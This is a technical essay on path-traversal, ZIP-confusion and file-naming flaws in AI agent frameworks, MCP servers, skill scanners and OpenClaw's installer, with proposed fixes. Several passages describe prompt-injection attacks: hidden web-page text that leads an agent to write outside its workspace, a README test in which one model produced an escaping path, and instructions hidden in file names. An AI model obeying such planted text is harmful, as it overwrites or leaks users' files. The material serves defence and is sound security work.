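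In April 2026, a path check in PraisonAI, a Python framework for running several agents together, failed because its steps were in the wrong order. According to OSV's *GHSA-693f-pf34-72c5* (2026), the framework's FileTools class normalised every path before checking it for `..`. A request for `/work/app/../notes.txt` had already become `/work/notes.txt` when the check ran, so it found nothing. A comment in the code incorrectly described the check as examining the original input.

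The check did refuse plain `../notes.txt`, because Python keeps a leading `..` when it normalises a relative path, so OSV's description of the check as "completely useless" is slightly unfair. The advisory suggests looking for `..` before normalising, but that is also too weak on its own, because the absolute path `/work/notes.txt` contains no `..` and the function never compared the path with a workspace. PraisonAI's developers first fixed the flaw in version 1.5.113.

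### A starting directory mistaken for a boundary

Agno is a Python framework whose PythonTools let a model save, read and run Python files in a base directory. The code joined the base directory to the file name the model supplied but did not check that the resulting path stayed inside that directory, so a name containing `..` could lead outside it.

Raza reported the path traversal flaw to Agno on 7 January 2026 (*Agno's PythonTools*, 2026). VulnCheck's *Agno PythonTools Path Traversal via joinpath file_name argument* lists reading, saving and running files as the affected actions. An attacker who can only write a file usually has to wait for another program to run it, but PythonTools also let the model run it.

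Agno's team replied the next day and announced a change of default. Agno's *Safer defaults* (2026) describes this as a breaking change, because the tools would now stay inside the base directory and some existing programs relied on access outside it. Developers can turn the restriction off with one setting, but HOL's *CVE-2026-76832* warns that doing so reopens the flaw. It lists 2.3.24 as the first fixed version.

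Raza was still waiting for a CVE number at the end of January, and the public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026), was published on 19 August. For seven months, a company that searched for vulnerable packages by CVE number would not have found this one.

Langroid, another Python framework, had a similar flaw. A developer could set `curr_dir`, and the file tools made it the process's working directory before opening the path the model supplied. Corgea's *Langroid* quotes a code comment that assumes the path "should be relative to the curr_dir". But changing the working directory does not stop a `..` or an absolute path from leading outside it.

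The reporter used Langroid's own tools to read one file outside the base directory and create another. The proposed fix resolves the base and target paths, then refuses the request unless the target is the base directory or is inside it. Because the check compares whole path components, it would not mistake `/work/app-old` for a path inside `/work/app`. The reporter suggested tests for absolute paths and symbolic links, and one to confirm that an ordinary name such as `src/main.py` still works. OSV's *CVE-2026-50181* (2026) dates the record to 9 July 2026, and Rapid7 lists version 0.64.0 as fixed.

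### Tools that bypass a check their neighbours use

By mid-2026, several projects had a good containment check somewhere in their code, and the flaws were in the tools that did not call it. PraisonAI provides the clearest series of examples. Its `write_file` function compared the path with the workspace, but only if the program had set a workspace. Corgea's *PraisonAI has an Arbitrary File Write in Python API* reports that the workspace value was always empty in production, so the check never ran.

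The attack in that advisory began with a web page containing tiny, off-screen text that a person would not see. The text resembled leftover settings, with fields for an output file and its content. One agent fetched the page. A second agent, which had the task of analysing the research and access to a `write_file` tool, wrote the content to the path on the page. The text contained no commands to the model, so a filter that searches for them would probably have missed it. The test used a single model, from DeepSeek, with automatic approval switched on, and the advisory gives no success rate.

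GitLab's *CVE-2026-47397* (2026) dates the flaw to 29 May and lists version 4.6.40 as the fix. When no workspace is set, `write_file` now limits writes to the current working directory instead of allowing them anywhere.

PraisonAI's developers did not apply this repair to the neighbouring tools. Corgea's *PraisonAI Code agent tools fail open without a workspace boundary* reports that in version 4.6.57 the tools for reading a file, replacing text and applying a patch still skipped the check if no workspace was set. The reporter found the same behaviour in versions as old as 3.9.24. The check worked when a program set the workspace first, as PraisonAI's official examples did. Developers who left it unset got no protection and no warning.

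The `multiedit` tool, which makes several changes to one file, had no path check under any setting, although OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3500* (2026) lists four related tools that did. The advisory's demonstration overwrote a file outside the workspace. An attempt to read one returned no content, but the reporter argues that text would leak whenever a requested edit matched. PraisonAI's chat bots approve tool calls automatically by default, so a stranger's message might be enough to cause an overwrite or a leak.

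GitLab's *GHSA-29w3-p9w9-wc47* (2026) lists 4.6.61 as the first safe version, but Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-57145* lists 4.6.62, so a cautious user would install 4.6.62. OSV suggests copying the check from its sibling tools into `multiedit` and adding protection for files that hold keys and passwords.

Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, had two functions in the same source file for resolving paths. One rejected `..`, but the other joined the path to the workspace and returned the result unchecked. zenniskayy (2026), in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, found that five of the agent's file tools called the unchecked one. The function that wrote the file did not check the path either, and in Agent Mode Theia normally applied changes without asking. If the text to be written was empty, Theia deleted the file.

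The report, dated 24 July 2026, shows that the flaw could at worst let an attacker run commands. A write outside the workspace could replace `.bashrc`, which Theia's built-in terminal on Linux runs when the user opens a terminal. In zenniskayy's test, the planted command ran as the administrator, partly because everything in the test container had administrator rights. An attacker would get less access on a well-configured server.

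zenniskayy also gave three models the writing tool and a README with hidden instructions. Nemotron 3 Super produced a path that left the workspace. MiniMax M3 called the tool but kept to a file inside the workspace, and Gemma 4 failed with an error. One trial for each model says little about how often any of them would comply. It is enough for zenniskayy's point that developers cannot treat a model's refusal as a security control.

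The report proposes sending all the file tools through the resolver that rejects `..`, resolving symbolic links, and repeating the containment check in the function that writes files. Repeating the check matters most in a project with many tools. A developer who adds a tool may forget the check, as PraisonAI's developers did, but the tool will still have to write through the function that repeats it.

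An agent can also bypass a file tool's path check by using shell commands, so protecting only the file tools is not enough. In September 2026 HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, had gained 31 commands that ran without approval or path checks. The code classed them as read-only, but they gave the agent access to files anywhere on the machine.

### How common the flaw is in MCP servers

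Individual advisories show that the mistake recurs but not how often. The widely quoted figure of 253 flaws in 118 MCP servers comes from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), which tested the tools with a purpose-built automated program. About a quarter of the flaws (64) were path traversal, making it the second most common type. Reflected output, in which a tool returns hostile text unaltered, was first with 115 cases, and log injection, in which an attacker inserts false lines into a log, was third with 58.

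The researchers began with 13,875 records in a public collection of MCP projects. They kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and removed duplicates and abandoned ones. Many of the remaining servers would not build, or needed an account or another program to work. 273 servers, with 3,405 tools in total, ran well enough to test.

For each tool, a language model read the description, selected the relevant checks from a set of 74, and wrote the first test inputs. A fuzzer, a program that tries many variations of an input, then ran the tool for 60 seconds, and for much longer on 34 of the servers. The language model did not help decide whether a result was a flaw.

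To detect path traversal in Python servers, the test program recorded every file that a tool opened. It resolved the file's path and the permitted directory to their canonical forms and reported a flaw if the file lay outside that directory. It could not monitor JavaScript servers this way, so it reported a flaw if a tool accepted a hostile path without an error. Acceptance is weaker evidence, since a tool might report success without touching the file. The researchers therefore reviewed all 508 candidates by hand, reproducing them and reading the code. They rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates.

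The result best describes servers that run without a password. Servers that work on local files are more likely to run without one than servers that need an online account, so the sample may overrepresent file tools, and path flaws with them. The 64 cases are individual flaws rather than servers, and they include unauthorised reading as well as writing, so they don't show that a quarter of MCP servers can overwrite files outside their workspace.

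The count may also be too low. Of the 253 flaws, 22 appeared only in the longer runs. Other scanners flagged some servers that ToFu did not, and about 63% of those had failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. An audit by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 of the 273 servers, almost the same number as ToFu, but ToFu had flagged only 71 of those 119.

The count of path traversal flaws seems fairly reliable within the sample. When Ananto and colleagues ran all 74 checks on every tool, without a model to select them, they found 13 genuine flaws that ToFu had missed, and none was path traversal. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' own machine, and a server for the note-taking program Obsidian followed a test path out of its collection of notes.

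### Who has to restrict the path

Maintainers and the people who report flaws often agree about what the code does but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. LangChain has long left much of the responsibility for security to developers who use its library. In its 2024 security file, preserved in a copy of the project, LangChain asks anyone reporting a flaw to first read what it considers a vulnerability and what it considers "developer responsibility". LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to limit an agent's permissions and consider running it in a container, and suggests consulting their company's security team if the application reaches files or databases.

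There is a reasonable case for leaving containment to the application or a container instead of the library. The right directory depends on the application, and a tool for tidying someone's home directory needs access to a large one. Agno's change of default broke programs that had a legitimate reason to use other directories. A container also limits every tool, including the shell, whereas a containment check in one file tool limits only that tool.

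People who report such tools as vulnerable focus on who controls the tool's arguments. Ananto and colleagues describe an attack in which an outsider writes out a complete tool call as text and asks the model to repeat it. The model only copies the text, but the harness recognises the format and runs the call. They reproduced this with six agent frameworks and concluded that "LLM-generated tool arguments must remain untrusted at execution time". JDP Security (2026) similarly accuses Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, of treating unpredictable model output as privileged system commands.

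The severity scores reflect this disagreement. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based partly on where the attacker must be, what privileges they need, and whether a victim must do something. These factors are hard to judge when the attacker's text reaches the tool through a model.

| Flaw | Attacker's position | Privileges needed | Victim's action | Score | Source |
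|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf file tools | Any network | None | None | 9.8 | HiddenLayer |
| PraisonAI `multiedit` | Any network | None | None | 9.1 | OSV |
| Eclipse Theia write tools | Any network | None | Required | 8.8 | zenniskayy |
| Agno PythonTools | Neighbouring network | None | Required | 8.5 | VulnCheck |
| Langroid file tools | Same machine | Low | None | 7.1 | Rapid7 |

Agno's score uses a newer version of the scale, so it is not strictly comparable. The attacks are still much alike, because in each case text that the agent reads can supply the path. HiddenLayer did not count the user's request to the agent as a victim's action, while zenniskayy did. The Langroid score is based on an attacker with an account on the machine. HOL scored Agno at 8.8, assuming the attacker could be on any network. The scores depend heavily on the deployment the scorer had in mind, so a developer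 choosing what to repair first should look at which outside text the agent reads.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models, gives the maintainers some support. Only 41 of the flaws needed a model's action for the attack to work, and the model chose a tool or wrote its arguments in only seven of those. Most path traversal flaws in these projects were conventional ones that an attacker could exploit with an ordinary web request. But the records date from 2023 to 2025, before most of the agent file tools described here had an advisory. About half of the 41 flaws that involved a model had a critical rating, a larger share than among conventional flaws.

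Neither side seems to defend a tool that lets file access escape a directory limit the developer has set. GitLab's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026) describes such a failure in LangChain itself. A file-search component checked the starting directory but not the search pattern or the files it found, so patterns and symbolic links could reach outside the configured root. The Langroid reporter's claim applied only if developers used `curr_dir` as a boundary, and the second PraisonAI reporter conceded that a configured workspace worked.

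The remaining dispute is over how a tool should behave when nobody has set a boundary, the question that LangChain's contributor left open in 2023. The reporters have the better argument. When a tool is confined by default, a developer who needs wider access gets an error the first time and can change a setting. A developer who forgets to restrict a tool that is open by default may not notice, because the program works in every test with ordinary file names.

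## Names and archives that hide what a file is, 2025 to 2026

A containment check controls where a file goes but doesn't establish what the file is. An agent can save a download where the user asked and still do harm if the scanner that approved it examined different contents, or if the user mistakes a program for a document.

### Two readings of one ZIP file

A program can read a ZIP archive from either end. Astral, the company behind the Python package installer uv, explains both methods in a 2025 security advisory. A streaming reader starts at the front and unpacks each entry as it arrives, which lets an installer begin work before the download finishes. Other readers start from the central directory at the end. Both methods produce the same files from an ordinary archive, but someone can deliberately build an archive that produces different results.

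Astral fixed two such disagreements in uv. The first involved entries that the central directory did not list. The ZIP specification treats this as invalid, but a streaming reader typically unpacks such entries anyway. The second involved the number that gives the central directory's position. The specification doesn't make clear whether to count from the start of the file or from the record at its end. Python's `zipfile` module and uv used different starting points, so one file could hold two archives and each program would find a different one.

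Comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its bytes, does not expose the trick, because both programs receive identical bytes. A scanner can therefore approve a harmless set of files while the installer writes a different set. An agent can run into the same problem if it lists an archive with a Python script and then unpacks it with a different program, because the listing may not match the files written to disk.

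Yufan You, Jianjun Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, measured how widespread these disagreements are among 50 ZIP readers written in 19 programming languages. Their program, *ZipDiff*, generated altered ZIP files, ran every reader on them and compared the extracted files. The main experiment consisted of five 24-hour sessions. The researchers traced the disagreements to 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them previously unknown.

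For each type of ambiguity, You and colleagues built sample archives and ran all 50 readers on them. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of readers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type.

That count covers archives an attacker has specially crafted, since the programs unpack ordinary archives in the same way. The attacker also has to know which two programs will handle the file, which is not hard to find out on a public marketplace with an open-source scanner and one usual installer. The researchers demonstrated five practical attacks. One got a file past the checks in secure email gateways, and another altered a signed Java package that the Spring Boot framework still accepted as genuine. Their reports led to CVE entries for Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot.

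### How PyPI and uv responded

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most Python programmers install packages, addressed the problem at upload. *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) lists the archives PyPI now rejects, including those whose local headers and central directory name different files, those with duplicate names, and those with extra data after the end. This protects everyone who installs from PyPI, whichever installer they use, but it doesn't cover packages from other sources, so Astral also changed uv. From version 0.8.6, uv refuses an archive if its local headers and central directory conflict. It also reads through to the end record, so that no second archive can follow the first.

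The stricter rules caused little disruption. Of the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages, 13,468 publish wheels, which are ready-built packages in ZIP format, and 13,460 of those had no faults. PyPI found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw there. A store whose packages come from a few standard build tools can be somewhat stricter than a general extraction tool, which has to accept legitimate mismatches.

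Each wheel contains a file called RECORD, which lists the other files and usually their hashes. Python's packaging standard requires an installer to fail if the archive and the list differ, but most installers skip this check. PyPI also began to email maintainers whose lists didn't match their archives, and said it would reject new uploads with such mismatches from 1 February 2026.

In the same announcement, PyPI recommended Python's `zipfile` module as a model for other developers. Two months later, in October 2025, `zipfile` received a CVE number for a flaw that could make it read an archive differently from other ZIP tools. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-8291* places the flaw in the handling of ZIP64, an extension of the format for very large archives. Alpha-Omega (2025), which funds security work on open-source software, says such flaws persist partly because backward compatibility requires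 developers to support old archive features and bugs for a long time.

A harness should not depend on all ZIP readers agreeing. It can instead unpack the archive once into a staging directory, a private directory where it checks files before moving them into place. The scanner examines the extracted files, and the harness installs those same files without opening the archive again. What another reader would have found then matters only if the agent passes the original archive on to someone else.

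### Archives that skill scanners do not open

A skill is a package of instructions and files that extends what an agent can do, and it is often shipped as an archive. Several companies offer scanners that look for malicious skills before installation. These scanners check only the files they open, and they may not open an archive inside a skill if it is nested too deeply, encrypted or too large.

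Cisco gives the most detailed account of these limits for its open-source Skill Scanner, which opens ZIP and TAR archives as well as Office documents. By default, it reports a high-severity finding if archives are nested more than three levels deep, and a critical one if the contents expand to more than 100 times their compressed size. Extraction stops at 50 MB or 500 files. Cisco's documentation lists no finding for that case, so a user might not learn that the scanner left the remaining files unread. The documentation also gives no rule for encrypted archives.

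The scanner reports binary files it can't interpret and calculates what percentage of the skill it could analyse. It rates 90% or more as low risk and less than 70% as high risk. The percentage is weighted by file size, so an unreadable 20 KB file, which has ample room for a harmful program, lowers the result for a 1 MB skill by only about two points. The finding about the individual file therefore deserves more attention than the overall percentage.

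NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, another open-source scanner, accepted ZIP files but could not analyse compiled or encrypted content, according to its May 2026 documentation. *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026), released in August, added detection of compiled Python files. Before the scan starts, Palo Alto Networks' *Prepare a Skill Package for Upload* limits each archive to one skill, 100 MB compressed and 500 MB uncompressed.

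Tencent's scanner had a worse flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026), it skipped compiled Python files, and a skill containing them could still be rated safe. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that other scanners also left some file types unread, and that Trail of Bits proposed a strict mode for Cisco's scanner that disallows files it can't scan.

In June, OpenClaw's *Skill format* allowed only text-based files in skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. By November, OpenClaw accepted all regular files regardless of extension, up to 50 MB in total, and gave its scanners the complete package. Developers can now include images or other data that their skills need, but the scanners have more kinds of files to check. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that until Tencent ships a fix for its scanner, one of those ClawHub uses,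 ClawHub rejects any skill with compiled Python files before that scanner runs. ClawHub also shows an audit that could not finish as an error, so users won't mistake it for a pass.

An agent, too, should by default refuse any file its scanner cannot inspect. Cisco's *Archive Files*, part of its firewall documentation, describes an option to block archives that are encrypted or nested too deeply. If an administrator doesn't block the deeply nested ones, the firewall reports only on the files it could inspect, and a partial report with no findings looks much like a report on an archive that was fully inspected and found clean.

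The refusal has to apply to the whole package, because a file that the scanner skips is still there when the agent installs the skill. This will block some harmless packages, such as bank statements in an encrypted archive or a research dataset that exceeds any sensible limit. The user can supply the password for the encrypted archive so that the harness can scan the unpacked files, and can raise the limit for the dataset's archive alone.

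### Names that mislead a reader or a command

The simplest false name has the wrong extension. Windows hides familiar extensions by default, so a program named `report.pdf.exe` appears in a folder as `report.pdf`. An agent sees the full name in a listing, but it may repeat only the first part to the user. Cisco's scanner uses Magika, a model that recognises more than 200 file types from their contents, and reports files whose extensions don't match their contents. A mismatch can be innocent, but a harness should still use a file's contents to choose which program opens it, and should not run a file merely because the model described it as a document.

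Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that control text direction in lines that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English. In a file name, one of these characters can make the last letters appear in reverse order, so that a program seems to have the extension of a picture or a document. The operating system still uses the stored name, which does not change. A harness can refuse these characters or display them as visible codes. Arabic and Hebrew names rarely need the characters that force a direction, because their letters already run from right to left.

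Look-alike letters are harder to deal with. The Cyrillic letter а and the Latin letter a have different Unicode code points but look the same in most fonts. A directory can therefore hold two files that both appear to be named `data.txt`, and a user who means to approve a change to one may approve a change to the other. Cisco's scanner checks for such letters. NVIDIA's scanner checks for both look-alike letters and direction characters in the descriptions of tools that an agent can call.

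On Linux and macOS, `ls` omits files whose names start with a dot by default, and the shell normally leaves them out when it expands `*`. An agent that runs `ls` after unpacking an archive can therefore miss a settings file that another program will later read. The agent should list hidden files too, or take the list from the extraction tool.

Many commands treat any argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a file name that starts with one can change what a command does. Suppose a directory contains a file named `-n` and the agent runs `cat *` to print every file. The shell replaces `*` with the file names, and `cat` treats `-n` as an option. It then numbers the lines of the other files and doesn't print the file named `-n`. This example does no damage, but some commands have options that delete files or start other programs.

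The containment check accepts a file named `-n` because the file is inside the workspace. Quotation marks don't help either, because the shell removes them before the command starts. The usual fix is to write `./-n`, which refers to the same file but doesn't start with a hyphen. Many commands also treat `--` as the end of the options. A harness that builds commands itself can add one or the other every time. If the model writes the command, it is safer to keep such names out of the workspace.

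### Names that carry instructions to a model

When an agent lists a directory, the harness returns the file names as text, and the model reads them along with the rest of its input. Most Linux file systems allow 255 bytes in a name, including spaces and punctuation, which is enough for a sentence or two of English. A name can therefore contain a prompt injection even if the file is empty and the agent never opens it. An archive can hold thousands of entries, so an attacker can fit much more text across many names. A harness that scans only file contents would miss this text.

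*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes an operating-system assistant of this kind, which searches a user's files by meaning and then acts on the results, for instance by finding last year's tax returns and moving them to a folder. An attacker may have written one of the files. In one of the paper's designs, a separate model call reads each file and can return only yes or no, so hostile text in one file can at most produce a wrong answer about that file.

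An attacker can get around this protection by putting instructions in a file's name instead of its contents, if the harness gives the matching names to the model that decides what to do next. The harness can prevent this by giving that model an identifier such as `file-17` instead of the name. The model then outputs a command to move `file-17`, and the harness looks up the path when it carries out the move. The paper describes a similar arrangement, in which a privileged model works with placeholders and never receives the untrusted text they stand for.

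Replacing file names with identifiers removes useful information. A model can often tell from the name `invoice-march.pdf` that it doesn't need to open the file, and a programming agent could hardly work on a project whose files had only numbers for names. Hiding names makes most sense for downloads and email attachments, where outsiders choose the names and the user's task seldom depends on their exact wording. In a software project, the harness can at least show each name as quoted data, with control characters visible and a length limit, which makes an injection less effective but doesn't rule it out.

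### The `nul` files that agents left on Windows

A model can also choose a harmful name with no attacker involved. In 2025, people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the Cursor editor on Windows found files named `nul` in their projects that they had not asked for and could not delete in the usual ways.

The cause was a mismatch between two shells, the programs that interpret typed commands. In the Windows Command Prompt, programmers discard a command's output by sending it to `nul`, a device name reserved by Windows. In Bash, the usual shell on Linux, the equivalent is `/dev/null`. The agents were running on Windows, so the model sometimes wrote `nul`. But the harness passed the command to Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, where `nul` has no special meaning. Git Bash therefore saved the output in an ordinary file named `nul` in the working directory.

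Git Bash could create the file because it uses a lower-level way of naming files that bypasses the reservation. Most Windows programs don't, so when File Explorer or the `del` command tries to delete `nul`, Windows interprets the name as the device instead of the file. Git could also fail to add the file to a project. The user can delete it by running `rm nul` in Git Bash, or by putting the prefix `\\?\` before the full path in a Windows command, which makes Windows interpret the name literally.

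Some users added an instruction telling the agent to use `/dev/null`. This helps, but the model may not follow it every time, particularly late in a long session. Because the harness starts the shell, it can specify which shell is in use in the tool's description and refuse commands that send output to a reserved name. A check in the file tool would not have caught these files, because the shell created them.

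*Parsing and other file-related bugs*, a university lecture by Glynos, also lists `AUX`, `CON`, `PRN`, `COM1` and `LPT1` as special names, and recommends that programs check for such names before opening a file. On many versions of Windows, a reserved name with an extension, such as `nul.txt`, can also refer to the device. A file tool that saves a summary as `nul.txt` may report success even though Windows has discarded the text. This is worse for the user than a file that is hard to delete, because nothing seems wrong until they look for the summary.

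Glynos also mentions alternate data streams, a Windows feature that attaches extra data to a file. A colon in the file name selects the stream. If a model puts a time such as `14:30` in a file name, which is harmless on Linux, Windows may write the text to a stream attached to a file named after the part before the colon, and that file will appear empty.

### A naming policy and its costs

These problems overlap enough that one function can handle most of them. Every tool that creates a file should call it, including the tools that download or unpack. For a file whose exact name doesn't matter, the function can work as follows:

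1. Generate the stored name in the program, for example `download-0042`, and add an extension that matches the contents.
2. Use only lowercase English letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, with a single dot before the extension. Start with a letter or digit, which rules out hidden files and names that look like options.
3. Create the file with an operation that fails if the name already exists, and try another number if it does.
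4. Keep the original name in a separate record as a label for the user.

The label is still text from an outsider, so a harness that prints it in a terminal has to make control characters visible, and one that shows it to the model brings back the risk of prompt injection. ClawHub similarly keeps the short name in a skill's web address separate from its catalogue name, and it doesn't silently rewrite names that came from other programs.

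If the task requires the original name, the function has to inspect the name instead of replacing it. It should first apply Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to a single form. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent, and some file systems treat the two as different names while others treat them as the same. Normalisation has to come before the other checks because some versions of it turn unusual characters into ordinary dots or slashes. It doesn't convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a, so look-alike letters need a separate check.

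The function then rejects names that contain control characters or colons, start with a hyphen, or match a reserved Windows name, with or without an extension. It should do this on Linux too, since a colleague may later copy the project to a Windows machine. It ignores capitalization when checking for collisions, and should overwrite a file only if the tool call specifies it. It should reject names that are too long instead of shortening them, which can remove the extension or make two names identical.

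The rules are least fair to people who don't write in English. Software that deletes every character outside the English alphabet can reduce a Japanese file name to its extension, so two different documents may end up with the same name. Converting the name to English letters keeps part of it but loses distinctions that matter to the reader. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so a 255-byte limit allows only 85 of them. Generating a new file name and keeping the original as a label avoids most of these problems inside the agent, but a user who opens the folder in an ordinary file manager sees only `download-0042.pdf`.

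Legitimate file names can mix scripts, so even a policy that allows letters from every script and warns only about suspicious mixtures can flag them. Japanese text regularly combines three scripts, and a Russian file name may include the Latin name of a product. Persian uses an invisible character to separate certain letters within a word, so banning all invisible characters would force users to misspell ordinary names. A warning is therefore more suitable than a refusal. It is most useful when a new name looks the same as one already in the directory, because the user might then confuse the two files.

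Programming tasks often need exact names. Git looks for `.gitignore`, Python for `__init__.py`, and the build tool Make for `Makefile`. All three break the rules for generated names. Some web frameworks also assign meaning to square brackets in file names. A harness that changed these names to fit the rules would break the project, and the error might not appear until much later. The harness has to allow such names in a software project, but it can ask the user before the agent creates or changes a hidden file that another program reads as settings.

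Archives have the same difficulty, because their files refer to one another by name. Renaming an image breaks the link from the web page that displays it, and renaming a file in a wheel makes the wheel's RECORD list wrong. The harness should either keep all the names or refuse the archive. Keeping them is reasonable if every name passes the checks and the archive gets its own new directory, where no existing file can collide with them.

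## Repeated repairs to archive installation in OpenClaw, early 2026

An installer that keeps an archive's original names has to control where each name leads, which takes more than checking the names. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, learned this while repairing package installation in six releases within about five weeks, from 2026.2.1 to 2026.3.8 (the version numbers roughly follow the calendar). Each repair fixed a real flaw, but the code still relied on another assumption that a later report proved wrong.

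### What OpenClaw installs from archives

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, passes messages from chat services to an agent that can read files and run commands. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, plugins that run inside the gateway, and hooks, which are scripts triggered by specific events. GCVE's *OpenClaw vulnerable to path traversal (Zip Slip) in archive extraction* (2026) lists the commands that unpack archives for skills, plugins and hooks, and a fourth command that fetches a program for the Signal messaging service. The archive can be a local file or a download.

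A copy of OpenClaw's plugin page tells users to "treat plugin installs like running code". Although a plugin can do whatever the gateway can, it still matters where its archive puts files, because extraction writes them to disk before the plugin loads. A misplaced file can therefore do damage even if a scanner or the user then rejects the package, and removing the package doesn't restore a file that the extraction overwrote. Some archives also contain only data or a helper tool that the user never meant to trust as much as a plugin. Under OpenClaw's security policy, a bypass of the path checks counts as a vulnerability, but the behaviour of a trusted plugin doesn't.

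### Names that the installer trusted

The first flaw was in how the installer turned a plugin's name into a directory name. Plugins are packages for npm, Node's package manager, and an npm name can begin with the package's owner, as in `@ana/calendar`. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has a Path Traversal in Plugin Installation* (2026), the installer dropped the owner and used the rest as the directory name. If the rest was `..`, the plugin's files went into the parent directory, where OpenClaw keeps its settings and other state. On Windows, the installer also accepted backslashes, which separate directories in a path, so a name could point to a location further outside the plugin directory.

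Every entry name in such an archive could be harmless and pass a containment check, because the attacker had moved the extraction root itself. Version 2026.2.1 fixed this flaw (GitHub advisory GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw) by restricting plugin identifiers and checking that the resulting directory is inside the extensions directory.

Skills had a similar flaw. OSV's *OpenClaw hardened the skill download target directory validation* (2026) reports that a skill's metadata could specify a download directory outside the one reserved for the skill's tools. Only an administrator could start that kind of installation. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15.

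One code change in version 2026.2.14 fixed two vulnerabilities in how OpenClaw handled the names inside archives. CVE-2026-28486 covers the install commands in general, and CVE-2026-28453 covers TAR archives, which OpenClaw passed to Node's `tar` package without checking the entry names itself.

OSV's *OpenClaw has Zip Slip path traversal in tar archive extraction* (2026) uses a `../` name as its example for TAR. The `tar` package skips such names by default, so the example should have failed with a current version of the package. The repair was still worthwhile because, without it, OpenClaw's safety depended on another project's default, as BBOT's did when it ran whichever `tar` command it found.

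OpenClaw also lacked protection against archives that unpack to an excessive size. GitLab's *OpenClaw affected by denial of service through unguarded archive extraction* (2026), which links to the same release, describes ZIP and TAR archives that could use up the processor, memory or disk during an installation or update.

### Links and directories that change

The new checks compared paths as text. Endor Labs' *OpenClaw* describes how this failed for ZIP archives (GHSA-jxrq-8fm4-9p58). If the extraction root already contained a symbolic link pointing outside it, an entry whose path went through the link passed the check, and the extractor wrote the file outside the root. An earlier package could have created the link, as in GNU tar's two-archive case, or the user could have, for example to keep large files on another disk.

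Version 2026.2.22 rejects symbolic links anywhere in the destination path and checks that the resolved path is inside the root. Where the operating system allows it, OpenClaw also opens the file with an option that rejects links. With that option alone, a link in place of a parent directory would still redirect the write, because the option applies only to the last component of a path, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*.

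This repair was for ZIP archives. OpenClaw's release notes first list protection against existing links for TAR and tar.bz2 archives in version 2026.3.11, more than two weeks later.

A check can also be correct when the program makes it and wrong a moment later. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25482* explains that OpenClaw checked the destination of a ZIP entry and then opened the file in a separate step. Suppose the installer is about to write `/work/job/out/docs/notes.txt`:

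1. The installer resolves the path and finds that `docs` is an ordinary directory inside the extraction root.
2. Another program renames `docs` and puts a symbolic link to `/srv/shared` in its place.
3. The installer opens the path it has just checked. The operating system resolves the path again, follows the new link and opens `/srv/shared/notes.txt`.

This is a check-then-use race. Inspecting the archive cannot reveal it, because the names in the archive never change. The interval between the check and the write may be very short, but an attacker gets a new chance with each entry, and an archive can have thousands. Repeating the check just before the write shortens the interval but does not remove it.

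Version 2026.3.2 fixed this flaw, GHSA-r54r-wmmq-mh84, by checking the file after opening it. OpenClaw now uses the operating system to identify the file it has open, instead of looking up the path again, and writes only to that file. The developers also had to make OpenClaw wait until after the check to empty an existing file, because emptying it earlier, as the old code did, would erase its contents before the check could protect them.

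Opening a file before checking it may still create an empty file outside the root if the file doesn't exist yet, even though the check then prevents any data from being written.

### The separate route for tar.bz2

Some skills came as `.tar.bz2` files, which are TAR archives compressed with bzip2. OpenClaw unpacked these with the `tar` command and a separate set of checks instead of its shared extraction code. As a result, according to OSV's *OpenClaw skills-install-download* (2026), an archive in this format could bypass the block on special entries, such as devices and pipes, and the limit on extracted size. The advisory, GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227, rates only the effect on availability, such as a full disk. Version 2026.3.2 fixed this flaw too.

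PraisonAI's developers made a similar mistake with file tools that did not call the path check that other file tools used. More routes of this kind later came to light in OpenClaw. OSV's *OpenClaw* reports that until version 2026.3.31, the code that uploaded TAR archives to a remote sandbox followed symbolic links. According to OpenClaw's September release notes, downloads of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models locally, had also begun to go through the shared extractor. A developer who hardens an extractor should therefore search the whole program for other places that unpack archives, including shell commands.

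### A tools directory checked once

The next flaw was in how the skill installer handled the directory that holds a skill's tools. It checked the directory's path at the start, then reused that path to download the archive and copy the files. GCVE's *OpenClaw's skills-install-download can be redirected outside the tools root* (2026) explains that someone with access to the machine could change where the path led after the check. This would redirect the installation even if the extractor handled every archive entry correctly.

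Version 2026.3.8, published on 9 March, fixed this flaw, GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2. The installer now works out the canonical path immediately after the check and derives all later paths from it. If someone changes the original path partway through, the installation fails instead of writing somewhere else.

### Writing through an open handle

These races are possible because a path is only text, which the operating system looks up again each time a program uses it. A program can avoid repeating the lookup by opening the directory and keeping the handle that the operating system returns, which is a number called a file descriptor on Unix. The handle refers to the original directory even if someone later renames that directory or puts a link in its place. An installer can open the extraction root once and create every file relative to its handle.

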